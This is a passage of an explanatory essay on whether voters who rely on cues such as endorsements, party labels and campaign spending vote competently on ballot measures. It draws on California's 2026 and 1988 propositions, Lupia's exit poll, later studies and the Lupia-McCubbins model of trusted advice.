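# Voting on trusted advice: when cues stand in for understanding, and what AI analysis changes

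## Voting without understanding the measure, and what counts as a competent vote

A ballot measure, called an initiative, a proposition or a referendum in some places, is a proposed law or policy that citizens accept or reject in a direct vote. California and about half of the other American states have initiatives and referendums (Baldassare and Klaus, 2026, *Affordability Is the Top Issue on California's November Ballot*), and most state legislatures can also put questions to voters. Voters rarely know much about these measures. Most take their lead from others, such as a party, a union, a newspaper or a better-informed friend. Political scientists have argued for decades about how well that works, and AI systems that can analyse policy have complicated the question.

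A Californian voting on 3 November 2026 faced, besides the candidates, fourteen statewide propositions, the most since 2016. Nine were citizens' initiatives and five came from the legislature. The campaigns spent nearly $1 billion on them, a record for state ballot measures according to the Turlock Journal's *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (2026).

On the ballot, Proposition 2 looked like a simple increase in the state's Rainy Day Fund and budget reserves. *Secretary of State Shirley N. Weber, Ph.D., Assigns Numbers to November Ballot* (California Secretary of State, 2026) reprints the official digest, which describes the mechanism. Under the existing rule, the state takes 1.5% of its General Fund revenue, adds whatever it collects in tax on capital gains above 8% of General Fund taxes, and puts half of the total into reserve. Proposition 2 would count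 capital-gains money between 8% and 10% at face value and everything above 10% at one and a half times its value, raise the ceiling on the fund from 10% to 20%, and exempt deposits from the state's constitutional spending limit. Opponents objected that the exemption would make taxpayer rebates less likely. To judge between the two sides, a voter needs to know how often capital-gains revenue passes 10%, how the spending limit works, and whether a dollar saved is worth more to the state than a dollar spent or returned.

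Propositions 40, 41 and 42 were harder still because they interacted. Proposition 40 would have levied a one-time tax of up to 5% on fortunes above $1 billion. Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on personal property, and its supporters presented it as protection for retirement savings. According to its summary, it would void any conflicting measure on the same ballot that received fewer votes. Someone who wanted to tax billionaires and also keep the state away from retirement accounts could therefore vote yes on both and help cancel the tax. James Adams, a political scientist at the University of California, Davis, told Riquelmy in *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures*, "I've spent my life in politics, and I wasn't sure where to come down." Proposition 40 failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026) reported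 that Proposition 42 passed with just over 51% of the vote, based on about 96% of ballots.

### Why learning little can be reasonable

Studying all fourteen measures properly would take many evenings, and a voter has little to gain from it personally. Political scientists call choosing not to study them "rational ignorance", and usually trace the idea to Anthony Downs's 1957 work on the economics of democracy.

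Studying a measure is worth p × d × B to a voter, where p is the chance that her single vote decides the result, d is how much studying raises her chance of picking the better side, and B is what the better outcome is worth to her. If B is $1,000, p is one in a million, and an evening's study raises her chance of choosing well from 50% to 80%, the evening is worth three-hundredths of a cent to her. A close race may not raise this value much, because a margin like Proposition 42's comes to more than 200,000 votes in an electorate of ten million.

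The result is different for a voter who cares about other people. If the better outcome is worth $100 to each of 30 million people, the same evening of study has an expected value of $900 and starts to look worthwhile. Rational ignorance therefore explains why a self-interested voter learns little, but it is a much weaker excuse for a public-spirited one.

But d depends on what she would have done otherwise. If a trustworthy endorsement already gives her a 75% chance of choosing well, study adds five points instead of thirty, and the $900 falls to $150. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for voting on advice depends on whether good advice delivers most of the benefit of study for almost none of the effort, and only evidence can settle that.

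### Cues and heuristics

A cue is a simple signal, such as an endorsement or a party label, that a voter uses in place of knowledge of the measure. The cue-giver is the person, group or institution whose stated position voters follow or vote against. A heuristic, or information shortcut, is the rule of thumb a voter uses to turn the cue into a decision.

People use cues and heuristics all day. The political scientist Arthur Lupia gave examples in *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, an article for the Los Angeles Times during California's 2003 recall election. A driver at a junction uses the traffic light as a cue and "go on green, stop on red" as a heuristic, instead of calculating the speed of every other car. Shoppers pick familiar brands, and parents choose schools because other parents recommend them.

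A cue is separate from the rule a voter applies to it, so two voters can use the same cue to reach opposite votes. The union SEIU United Healthcare Workers West sponsored the billionaire tax, which gave people who like the union a reason to vote yes and people who don't a reason to vote no.

California prints cues for voters on the ballot by listing each measure's supporters and opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law requiring this in September 2022 (California Assembly Democratic Caucus, 2022). The reason given in a draft of the California Legislature's *Ballot DISCLOSE Act* is that knowing who supports and opposes a measure helps voters evaluate it. The list of opponents is limited to 125 characters, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Elections Committee. For Proposition 40, the California Secretary of State's *Quick Reference Guide* listed Senator Bernie Sanders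 and the healthcare workers' union as supporters, and the state's primary-care, school-board and taxpayers' associations as opponents.

Many groups also publish full slates of recommendations. The California Teachers Association's *2026 November General Election Initiative Recommendations* (2026) backed Proposition 3, which makes an existing tax on high incomes permanent, and opposed the billionaire tax. A teacher who trusted her union could therefore vote to keep one tax on the rich and reject another without reading either measure. The League of Women Voters of California's *Ballot Recommendations* (2026) came with a two-page summary.

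Sometimes the cues conflict. Adams and another political scientist, Kimberly Nalder, told Riquelmy that divisions among prominent Democrats had defeated the billionaire tax in a year when Democrats were winning almost everything else. Other measures come with hardly any cues. Proposition 5, on the procedure for recalling state officials, had no listed supporters or opponents, and neither side spent money on it. Nalder described voters figuring it out largely from the text. The morning after the election, it led by 50.3% to 49.7%.

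### The optimists and the doubters

Two books from 1991, one by Samuel Popkin and the other by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock, were optimistic about voters who rely on cues. *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* (Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue, 2023) summarizes this literature as claiming that cues are easy enough to apply for people to make up for knowing little about politics. Lupia explained why that might be so. If voters know that the National Rifle Association or the Sierra Club wants what they want, and that its staff know the subject, following its endorsement can lead them to the same vote they would have cast after studying the measure. He had already tested the idea on California's 1988 insurance-reform votes, which the next section covers. He added that voters need enough competing endorsers to choose from, and that it helps a good deal if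 they can see who paid for a campaign.

The doubters reply that a cue is useless without some knowledge to go with it. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter argued in 1996 that applying cues takes knowledge of the political context, and James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk took the argument further in 2000. Even the party label, the simplest cue, has this problem. To infer from it how a representative voted on a bill, a person must know the representative's party and which party supported the bill. Similarly, a voter who has never heard of the union learns nothing from seeing "SEIU United Healthcare Workers West" on a ballot. Kuklinski and Quirk wanted the optimists to show that most citizens routinely use particular heuristics in particular situations, and that doing so leads them to good or at least reasonable decisions. Bergan and colleagues think scholars still haven't shown either, largely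 because they have seldom stated what a good decision would be.

### What a competent vote is

A competent vote is the vote a person would cast if they knew the consequences of each option for what they care about.

Whether a vote is competent by this standard doesn't depend on the voter's values. A billionaire and a clinic nurse can vote on opposite sides of a wealth tax and both vote competently. It also doesn't depend on how the voter reached the decision. On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip produces a competent vote half the time, so researchers need to compare many votes with chance before they can conclude that a cue helps.

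"Knew the consequences" is an idealisation, because on many measures even the experts have only estimates. In June 2026 the state's official summary of Proposition 40 described a *likely* continuing loss of hundreds of millions of dollars or more a year in income tax. The version in *General Election* (Johnson, 2026), circulated to county officials in July, described a *possible* loss of less than $1 billion. The two are compatible, but a voter worried about the state budget might react to them differently. In practice, the standard is the vote a person would cast on the best estimates available at the time.

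Nobody can observe that vote directly. Researchers have found four ways to approximate it.

The most common way to judge whether a vote is competent is to compare people who know little with people who know a lot. Lupia described comparing two groups of voters who are alike in age, income, education, gender, religion, marital status and place of residence, but who differ in how much detailed political information they hold, to see whether they vote alike. He reported that they often do, and that less-informed voters usually stick with their choice when researchers later supply the missing information. The well-informed group is the benchmark, but its members may be wrong too. Kuklinski and Quirk observed that even the relatively well informed fall short of being well informed, and Bergan and colleagues add that politically sophisticated people can be more inclined to reason in their party's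 favour.

A researcher can instead compare a vote with the voter's own stated preferences, for example by asking what she thinks about taxing the rich and then checking whether her vote fits. This test can misjudge voters. Mark Baldassare, who runs statewide surveys for the Public Policy Institute of California, told the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple California ballot measures remain undecided as vote tally continues* (2026) that a majority in his poll wanted to tax the wealthy. By this test, many people who voted against Proposition 40 in November 2026 made a mistake. But Governor Newsom and others had warned that its tax would drive billionaires out of the state and damage later budgets, and a voter who believed them could oppose it while still wanting the rich to pay more. A general opinion can be too broad to show how someone should vote on a particular measure, and the voter may have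 picked it up from the same party that told her how to vote.

Scholars of candidate elections use a fuller version called "correct voting". They record several of a voter's priorities and how much each matters to her, work out which option serves them best overall, and count her vote as correct if it matches (a later section gives the results). For example, if a voter gives healthcare funding a weight of 3 and a stable state budget a weight of 2, and a tax would help the first and harm the second, the correct vote is yes, by one point. Swapping the weights would make it no. The verdict also depends on the researcher's judgement of what each option would do, which is in dispute when the measure is complicated.

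The last method avoids that judgement by using questions with a known answer. Bergan and colleagues described randomly chosen members of the US House of Representatives, without their names, and asked people to judge how each had voted on a set of bills. Each profile gave the member's party, which was a very good guide on these bills, and a varying number of irrelevant details. An online sample of the public did badly, and so did its most attentive members. State legislators were much more accurate on the same test, which suggests that the task was feasible and that the public lacked the knowledge to do it well. There was evidence that the irrelevant details made both groups less accurate. This is probably the cleanest of the four tests, but also the furthest from a ballot measure, because knowing how a politician voted is different from knowing which policy would serve you, and no one has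 a record on election day of what a new law will do.

### Measures defended by AI analysis

All four tests date from a time when someone in the chain of advice could, with effort, understand the measure. The taxpayers' association and the unions both had people who could read a reserve formula.

Marketplace (2026), an American public-radio programme on business, reported that people were already using generative AI to sort through California's fourteen propositions, and its correspondent David Brancaccio tried three chatbots. Suppose that a future measure replaces the Rainy Day Fund formula with one that an AI system designed, and that its sponsors defend it with the system's own simulations of thousands of possible recessions. The voter cannot evaluate that analysis, and neither can her union, her party or the League of Women Voters.

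A voter who doesn't understand the measure still has to vote, and she will still look for a cue. Her advisers may be endorsing work they can't check. Advisers who normally disagree may have consulted the same AI models and picked up the same errors. Or the endorsement she sees may be forged.

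## The 1988 California insurance votes and later tests

The best-known evidence that a cue can stand in for knowledge comes from California's November 1988 ballot. Voters faced 29 propositions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll* (1988), and five of them were rival plans for car insurance. Consumer Watchdog, the group behind one of the plans, says premiums were rising by 11% a year.

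Insurance interests sponsored three of the five measures, as the Los Angeles Times reported in September 1988. Proposition 104 would have brought in no-fault insurance, in which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash. Proposition 106 would have limited the share of a settlement that a lawyer can keep. Proposition 101, which the insurance executive Harry Miller backed, would have cut the damages that injured people could recover. The state's trial lawyers sponsored Proposition 100, which promised good drivers lower rates and did not change lawyers' fees. Proposition 103 came from a consumer group with ties to the campaigner Ralph Nader. It ordered a 20% cut in rates, required insurers to get state approval for new rates, and banned redlining, the practice of setting prices or refusing cover based on neighbourhood.

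Some of the measures would also have cancelled each other. The official *Proposition Summary* for Proposition 100 listed conflicting parts of 101, 104 and 106 that it would void. According to Consumer Watchdog, Proposition 104 would have cancelled 100, 101 and 103.

| Proposition | Main sponsor | No-fault cover | Good-driver discounts | Limit on lawyers' fees | Ban on redlining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
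| 100 | Trial lawyers | No | Yes | No | No | Failed |
| 101 | A state assemblyman and an insurance executive | No | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| 103 | Consumer group with ties to Nader | No | Yes | No | Yes | Passed |
| 104 | Insurance industry | Yes | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| 106 | Insurance industry | No | No | Yes | No | Failed |

The insurers spent more than $60 million and the trial lawyers' campaign about $15 million, the Los Angeles Times reported two days before the vote. Consumer activists had about $2 million. On 9 November the paper put the total at more than $81 million, more than three times the previous record for a California campaign. In a poll published in the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988) eight days before the election, 81% said the television commercials had made the insurance issues more confusing, and 15% said more understandable. Neither major party had backed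 any of the five plans, so voters could not rely on party labels.

### Lupia's exit poll

Arthur Lupia surveyed voters in one city as they left the polls to find out whether people who knew little about the five measures could vote as if they knew a lot. He published the results as *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994).

Four questions tested respondents' knowledge. Each named one provision from the table above, such as no-fault cover, and asked which of the five propositions would enact it. Lupia gave a point for each of the twenty pairings of provision and proposition that a respondent got right, and counted a score of 10 or more as high knowledge. He also recorded whether respondents knew the insurance industry's position on each proposition, the cue he was interested in.

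The informed benchmark was the group of high scorers who also knew the industry's position. Lupia measured how far every other group's vote was from theirs. If 60% of the benchmark group and 55% of another group voted yes on a measure, the gap was five points. The gaps below come from a political scientist's reanalysis of Lupia's original data, which was posted on a personal website for the article's 25th anniversary and was not peer reviewed.

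| Proposition | Low knowledge, knew the industry's position | High knowledge, didn't know it | Low knowledge, didn't know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 101 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 103 | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
| 104 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
| 106 | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

People who scored badly on the knowledge questions but knew where the insurers stood voted almost exactly like the benchmark group. Low scorers who didn't know the insurers' position differed from that group by 27.5 points on average. The gaps on Proposition 101 were small for everyone, probably because it was so unpopular that the groups had little room to differ. The 49-point gap on Proposition 103 matters most because that measure passed with only 51.1% of the vote.

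### Why the cue worked

Drivers have to buy insurance, and they need no expertise to see that insurers want different things from a law on premiums than they do. A driver could therefore take the industry's support for a measure as a reason to vote no. *Shortcuts to Deliberation?* (Binder, Boudreau and Kousser, 2011) points out that Lupia assumed voters saw it this way, and the assumption seems safe. A Gallup poll that week had ranked insurance salespeople near the bottom for honesty and ethical standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer Backlash* (1988). Consumer Watchdog, which is not a neutral source, thinks the insurers' heavy spending itself showed the public which side to oppose. But the insurers had also put money through groups with consumer-friendly names, so learning their position took some attention.

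In Lupia's statistical model of the vote on Proposition 103, knowing that the industry opposed the measure raised the log-odds of a yes vote by 3.35, less 0.20 for each point the voter scored on the knowledge scale. For a voter with an even chance of voting yes without this cue, the cue would raise that chance to about 91% if she scored 5, but only to about 59% if she scored 15. These figures are rough, since the models predicted individual votes hardly better than guessing, but they fit the idea that a cue does more for people who know less.

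Some of the other cues voters had pointed the other way. The Los Angeles Times' editorial *Insurance* (1988) urged a yes on Proposition 100, the trial lawyers' measure, and a no on Proposition 103, arguing that 103's rate cuts were largely illusory. Voters passed 103 and rejected 100, which got 40.9% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 100*.

Three months later, voters seemed content. The Los Angeles Times' *Public's Enthusiasm Over Prop. 103 Passage Has Risen, Poll Finds* (1989) reported that nearly two-thirds of Californians surveyed thought passing the measure was a good thing, though most doubted they would ever see the 20% cut. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because people can be glad to have beaten the insurers without knowing whether the law served them.

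### Doubts about the benchmark

The main weakness of the comparison is that the benchmark voters, who had passed the knowledge test, also knew the insurers' position and may have followed it as much as anyone else did. The middle column of the table suggests this. On Proposition 106, high scorers who didn't know the insurers' position were 26 points from the benchmark, while low scorers who did know it were two points away.

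This may support Lupia's view. Knowing who gains from a law may be more useful than knowing its clauses, in which case the cue carried the information that mattered. Or informed and uninformed voters may have voted alike because both disliked insurance companies. The poll can't separate these explanations, because the comparison used no measure of what each voter wanted from insurance reform. The knowledge questions don't settle it either, because they tested whether people could match a provision to a proposition number, not whether they knew what the provision would do to premiums.

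Voters who knew the industry's position may also have been more likely to follow the news or have a well-informed spouse, for example. An exit poll can identify who knew the cue, but it can't show how they would have voted without it.

The 2019 post raises a more technical problem with the scoring. Thirteen of the twenty pairings were false, and Lupia gave a point for each false pairing that a respondent left unticked. Someone who left the whole test blank would have scored 13 and counted as highly knowledgeable, while someone who ticked "don't know" four times would have scored zero. Guessing also earned points. A person who ticked one box per question and got all four wrong still scored 9, and one who got a single question right scored 11. In the post's simulations, about half of the simulated respondents who ticked boxes at random landed in the high-knowledge group, compared with 71% of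 the real respondents.

The author rescored the answers by adding a point for each correct tick, subtracting one for each wrong tick and ignoring blanks. With the threshold for high knowledge set at 2, about half of the real respondents passed, compared with about 5% of the simulated guessers. About a fifth of Lupia's respondents moved from the high-knowledge group to the low one.

After rescoring, low-knowledge voters who knew the industry's position were 8.4 points from the benchmark on Proposition 100, 3.2 on 101, 3.4 on 103, 6.4 on 104 and 8.4 on 106. Those who didn't know it were 11 to 36 points away. Lupia's pattern still holds, but the match with the benchmark is no longer nearly perfect. The pattern is also somewhat fragile. When the author raised the threshold to 3, low-knowledge voters with the cue were 10.5 points off on Proposition 103, further than high-knowledge voters without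 it, who were 7 points off.

Lupia's 1991 dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, already drew on a survey of insurance-reform voters. In its abstract, he warned that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can vote for the outcome they like least, and he had never claimed that cues always prevent this.

### A test against voters' own preferences

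Proposition 7, on California's November 2008 ballot, let researchers add what Lupia's comparison left out. The measure would have required utilities to get at least half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Peter Sperling, heir to the University of Phoenix fortune, funded a campaign of almost $10 million for it. Utilities such as Pacific Gas & Electric led the opposition, which spent about $30 million.

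For Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins's *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, student volunteers approached every other voter leaving 13 polling places in San Diego and completed 1,002 interviews. Early in each interview, they asked whether the voter favoured making utilities use substantially more renewable energy, "even if it means higher electricity rates". About eight minutes later, they asked how she had voted on Proposition 7. If the two answers agreed, the researchers counted her vote as reasoned.

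Three other questions measured what each voter knew. Two tested facts about the measure: the percentage it required and whether it limited increases in energy bills (it didn't). The third tested the cue, whether the gas and electric companies had supported or opposed the measure. Only 2.4% of voters got all three right.

Overall, 26.4% had voted against their own stated preference. Burnett and colleagues modelled the votes of the 717 people who had answered all the necessary questions, controlling for age, income, education, party, ideology and general political knowledge. Voters who knew the utilities' position voted much like voters who knew the facts, as Lupia would have predicted. But neither group voted in line with its own preferences more often than voters who knew nothing about the measure.

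Evidence that a cue makes uninformed people vote like informed ones supports the optimistic view of cues only if the informed ones vote well, and on Proposition 7 they had no measurable advantage.

The result has three limitations. Splitting the 717 people by what they knew and whether they favoured renewable energy gives sixteen groups averaging about 45 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the cue. Almost 72% of the sample had college degrees, about twice the share in the city, so its less-informed members may have been unusually good at working out what a measure would do from its ballot summary. The cue was also harder to use than the one in 1988, because a voter who wanted more renewable energy could take the utilities' opposition as a sign that the measure would hurt the companies' profits, and vote yes, or that it would be expensive and unworkable,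 and vote no.

The preference question was also broader than the measure, like the poll question about taxing the wealthy. Burnett and colleagues accept that some supporters of renewable energy may have voted no because they saw flaws in the law, but add that the supporters who voted yes would then be the ones who made a mistake. In their model, better-educated and more politically knowledgeable voters were more likely to vote no, possibly because they had noticed such flaws.

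### The "defensive no"

Most mismatches on Proposition 7 were no votes from people who favoured renewable energy. Of those voters, 35.7% voted no, while only 12.5% of voters who didn't favour it voted yes. Burnett and colleagues connect this to the 1998 argument by political scientists Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan that voters facing a complicated measure tend to vote no to protect themselves.

Suppose a voter thinks a measure is as likely to cost her $200 a year as to save her $200. On average she expects to gain nothing, so if losing $200 would bother her more than gaining $200 would please her, she should vote no. She also knows roughly what the existing law costs her because she has lived under it. Rejecting the measure leaves her free to support a better one later, whereas a bad law can be hard to remove. Voting no when unsure requires no cue from anyone, so it takes less effort than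 the other heuristics.

Defensive no votes protect people from bad laws but also defeat good ones. If a third of a measure's natural supporters vote no out of caution, it needs far more than a bare majority of sympathisers to pass. Politicians and campaigners have long known this. In October 1988, the Los Angeles Times's report on its poll quoted a prediction that many people would skip some propositions or vote no because it felt safest.

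It remains uncertain how common the defensive no is. On Proposition 7, the opponents outspent the supporters three to one, and their advertising may have persuaded renewable-energy supporters who weren't especially cautious to vote no. The 1988 data also contain a counterexample, since the signs in Lupia's model imply that low-knowledge voters who didn't know the industry's position were more willing than the benchmark group to vote for Proposition 106, the limit on lawyers' fees. Perhaps the limit sounded good to people who didn't know who was backing it. In 2026, the early count was almost evenly split on Proposition 5, the recall measure that neither side spent money on. That is hard to reconcile with a strong habit of voting no when in doubt.

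### Other votes in California and Switzerland

Michael Binder found more encouraging results in exit polls on other Californian measures in 2008, which Binder and colleagues summarise. In February, voters decided on four agreements that let Native American tribes install more slot machines in return for paying the state more. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger supported them. Voters who knew this and felt that he represented people like them were ten percentage points more likely to vote in line with their own preferences. Among the least politically informed, those who knew his position were 14 points more likely to do so.

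Binder looked at two measures on the same November ballot as Proposition 7, one on parental notification for abortions and one banning same-sex marriage. Knowing where Planned Parenthood and the two parties stood added five points, and more than seven for the least politically aware. Those gains are smaller, probably because most people already knew their views on abortion and marriage.

Binder's results and the Proposition 7 study don't necessarily conflict. The ten-point February figure is for people who both knew the governor's position and trusted him to represent them. Burnett and colleagues counted everyone who knew the utilities' position, whatever they thought of utilities. Knowing an endorsement might only help people who also have a view of the endorser, and San Diego's voters may have had no clear view of how an electricity company's interests compared with theirs.

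Switzerland suits a repeat of Lupia's comparison because it holds national referendums several times a year and its parties issue voting recommendations. Thomas Christin, Simon Hug and Pascal Sciarini repeated it there in 2002. According to Binder and colleagues, they found that poorly informed voters who knew the parties' recommendations voted more like well-informed voters than those who didn't know them. The cue was a party's advice instead of an industry's interest, so Lupia's pattern doesn't depend on voters having a disliked group to vote against. Like Lupia's study, the Swiss one has the weakness of treating well-informed voters as the benchmark.

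Another Swiss researcher, Hanspeter Kriesi, studied 210 votes held between 1981 and 2004 and found that political elites had much more success influencing the public when they formed a united coalition across parties. This shows that cues are powerful, but not whether the public was better off for following them.

Barbieri's draft conference paper *Informed or Influenced?* (2024) comes closer to answering that question. He surveyed 1,157 people in California after votes on two rival sports-betting measures in November 2022, and 1,823 in Switzerland after votes on a minimum corporate tax and a climate law in June 2023. Each person rated three arguments for a measure and three against it, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The person's score is the total for the supporting arguments minus the total for the opposing ones, so it can range from −12 to 12. Someone who rated the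 supporting arguments 2, 1 and 1 and the opposing ones 1, 0 and −1 would score 4, and a yes vote would be consistent with her views.

People's scores predicted their votes well. Knowing more about the content of the measure made no difference to whether people's votes matched their scores, which is similar to the San Diego finding fourteen years earlier. Knowing the positions of parties, interest groups or the government made people more likely to vote consistently with their scores when those positions matched their own view of the arguments, and less likely when they conflicted with it.

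A voter who follows her party against her own reading of six arguments counts as inconsistent on this test. She may have been misled, but her party may also know something about the measure that was not in the six arguments, and then following it could be the competent vote. Which of these happened depends on whether the party shares her goals and understands the measure better than she does.

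## When it is reasonable to follow someone else's advice

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, who also worked on the Proposition 7 study, modelled when a voter will believe an adviser and when she is right to. The adviser, who is free to lie, could be a party, a union, a newspaper or a friend.

### The model

*Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) describes a game between a speaker and a receiver. In a ballot measure vote, the receiver is a voter choosing between yes, whose effects she doesn't know, and no, which keeps the law as it is. The speaker tells her either that the measure would leave her better off or that it would leave her worse off. Her choice affects him too, so he cares how she votes.

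She is unsure about three things, and the model assigns each a probability. The chance that the measure is good for her is b. The chance that the speaker has common interests with her, meaning he gains when she chooses well, is c. The chance that he knows whether the measure is good for her is k.

Suppose a voter will do whatever a speaker says. A speaker who knows the answer and shares her interests will tell her the truth, because that gets them both what they want. A speaker who knows the answer but has conflicting interests will lie about whether a measure is good for her. A speaker who doesn't know the answer will say whatever he thinks will produce the result he prefers.

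The voter can't see which of these speakers she is listening to. Lupia and McCubbins prove that in equilibrium, where neither voter nor speaker could do better by changing strategy alone, she will believe him only if c is above one half and k is above zero. If c is exactly one half, he is as likely to be a liar as an honest adviser, so his statement doesn't change her beliefs. If k is zero, he has no information to give her. When she has no reason to listen, it makes no difference to him what he says, and game theorists call this "babbling".

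These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because what she stands to gain or lose matters too. Suppose the measure is equally likely to help or hurt her, c is 0.8, and a speaker who didn't know which would urge a no vote anyway. Only speakers who know will then recommend a yes vote, and 80% of them are honest. If a good measure would gain her $100 and a bad one would cost her $300, following a yes recommendation is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $300, or $20 on average. If a bad measure would cost her $500, following it is worth −$20, and she should vote no. The "defensive no" can therefore be sensible even for someone with a fairly trustworthy adviser.

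In this case, a yes recommendation generally persuades her only if bG / ((1 − b)L) is at least (1 − c)/c, where G is her possible gain and L her possible loss. A similar limit applies to warnings. If k is only 0.5 and she could gain $200 or lose $100, she should vote yes even when he calls the measure bad, because he might be saying so out of ignorance.

Both c and k are the voter's own beliefs about the speaker, and they may be wrong. A fraud she believes is on her side persuades her as well as a real ally would. Lupia therefore separates persuasion, which depends on the voter's beliefs about the speaker, from competence. A voter who doesn't know enough herself chooses competently only if those beliefs are correct.

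### A simplified example

A simpler calculation, which is not Lupia and McCubbins's own formula, illustrates how much a cue is worth. Let s be the probability that the cue-giver wants the outcome that is good for the voter, and q the probability that the cue-giver is right about what the measure would do. The voter has no idea which side is better, so on her own she has an even chance of choosing well.

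A cue-giver who shares a voter's interests recommends the side he thinks is good for her, and he is right with probability q. A cue-giver with opposite interests recommends the side he thinks is bad for her, so he recommends the good side only if he misjudges the measure, which happens with probability 1 − q. If s is the probability that he shares her interests, he recommends the side that is good for her with overall probability sq + (1 − s)(1 − q).

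An expert cue-giver with q = 0.9 and s = 0.8 gives the right advice 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% of the time, which is much better than a coin toss. If s = 0.5, his advice is right 50% of the time and is worthless, however much he knows. If s = 0, it is right only 10% of the time, so a voter who does the opposite of what he recommends is right 90% of the time. A known enemy is therefore more useful to her than a stranger or the friend with s = 0.8.

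The same expression can be written as ½ + 2(s − ½)(q − ½), so expertise and shared interests multiply each other, and if either s or q is one half, the other adds nothing. This also fits the conditions in the original model. If a speaker who doesn't know is right half the time, then q = ½ + k/2, so q is above one half whenever k is above zero.

The more a voter already knows about a measure, the less reason she has to follow someone else's advice. If she has studied it and would be right 80% of the time by herself, she shouldn't let an adviser who is right 74% of the time overrule her. Advice should therefore help people who know least the most. Lupia's exit poll suggested this, and the experiments described below found it more directly.

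### Opponents who expect voters to do the opposite

The calculation for s = 0 assumes that the opponent hasn't noticed what the voter is doing. Suppose a company wants a measure to fail, and voters always do the reverse of what it says. The company will announce that it supports the measure. Voters who work this out will start taking its announcements at face value, and then the company will go back to lying. Neither side can settle on a strategy, and the announcements carry no information. This is why the model has no useful equilibrium when c is below one half.

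Visible campaign spending solves the problem because it makes a false signal expensive. A company can announce support for a measure it wants to defeat without spending anything. If it spent $20 million advertising in favour of that measure, it would lose the money and probably win the measure some votes from people who have never heard of the company. Only spending against the measure helps the company. The size of the budget also indicates how much the company has at stake. If it believes that a $20 million campaign cuts the measure's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, it must expect the measure to cost it at least $100 million.

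A voter who sees a company funding the no campaign learns which result it really wants. If she knows that she gains when the company loses, as California's drivers could assume about insurers in 1988, she can safely vote yes. If she doesn't know that, as with the utilities on Proposition 7, she can't tell from the spending how she should vote.

She can also listen to an opponent when he talks to his own side. Wikisum's *Lupia and McCubbins. 1998. The Democratic Dilemma*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, gives the example of a Democrat watching the conservative talk-show host Rush Limbaugh address Republicans. Limbaugh has reason to be truthful with people who share his goals, so the Democrat can use what he tells them.

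### Checking, penalties and costly effort

Lupia and McCubbins call such features of the setting "external forces", which can make a statement believable even if the voter doesn't trust the speaker.

In the model, there is a probability v that a check replaces the speaker's statement with the true one. The voter doesn't know whether anyone has checked a particular statement. In the simplified example, the chance that the advice is right becomes v + (1 − v)(sq + (1 − s)(1 − q)). An adviser with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 is probably hostile, and his advice is right only 26% of the time without checking. With a 50% chance of a check, it is right 63% of the time. It becomes better than a coin toss once v passes about one third. Newspapers and rival campaigns do this checking in real elections, but they usually publish corrections after voters have heard the claim, and some voters miss them.

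If the penalty for lying is larger than anything a speaker could gain by deceiving a voter, he will tell the truth even if he is her enemy, and she can believe him without caring about his motives. A smaller penalty reduces what he gains by lying but doesn't guarantee that he will tell the truth.

Lupia points out that legislators also rely on shortcuts for most of the hundreds or thousands of bills before them, and that they delegate fact-finding to committees, civil servants and experts. But legislators can stop listening to an adviser who has misled them, and the adviser will need them again next year. The sponsor of a single ballot measure may never need the voters again, and so has less to lose by misleading them.

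Costly effort means that the speaker has to give something up to make any statement at all, as the company did when it paid for advertising. A person who does this must expect the result to be worth more to him than what he gives up.

Penalties and costly effort don't make a sincere but mistaken adviser more reliable. They can make up for a low s but not a low q, and a low q is the problem with advisers who repeat AI analysis they can't check.

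### Tests with coin tosses and talk-show hosts

Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in a laboratory. A subject predicted the result of a coin toss she couldn't see and earned $1 for each correct prediction. An adviser first told her "heads" or "tails". In some trials the experimenters paid the adviser when she was right, and in others when she was wrong. In other trials, hidden rolls of a die decided whether the adviser knew the result and whether he gained from her being right or wrong, so the subject knew only the probabilities, like the voter in the model. Some trials added a penalty for lying, a fee for speaking or a chance that the experimenters would check the adviser's statement.

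The researchers expected subjects to believe the adviser and predict well only when penalties or checks were strong enough. According to Wikisum, the results supported all of the book's hypotheses, at least in this setting. Lupia concludes that people can choose competently without detailed knowledge in a range of experimental environments. A coin toss suits the theory well, though, because no one knows anything about it beforehand, while voters usually have some opinion about taxes or schools before an adviser speaks.

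In a more political study, interviewers surveyed 1,464 people on whether spending money to build more prisons was a good idea. A fifth of them heard no endorsement. The rest heard that either Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, a liberal host, supported or opposed the spending. The interviewers also asked how much the host knew about the effects of building the prisons, and how often the respondent agreed with him on political issues.

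If the model is right, an endorsement should have the most influence on people who believe that the host is knowledgeable and that they usually agree with him, and less as either belief weakens. Lupia reported that perceived knowledge and trust were the fundamental influences, and that ideology mattered because it affected those two perceptions. So a conservative who thought Limbaugh knew nothing about prisons had no reason to follow his advice on them.

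The order of the survey's questions may be a weakness. Lupia lists the prison question before the ones about Limbaugh. If the interviewers asked them in that order, some people who already favored building prisons may have rated Limbaugh as knowledgeable because he agreed with them.

### Which people gain from a cue

Cheryl Boudreau ran a more demanding version of the laboratory test in *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?* (2007). She asked people to solve maths problems from the SAT, the American college-admission test. The problems had definite right answers, the participants already knew something about the subject, and their SAT scores measured their ability.

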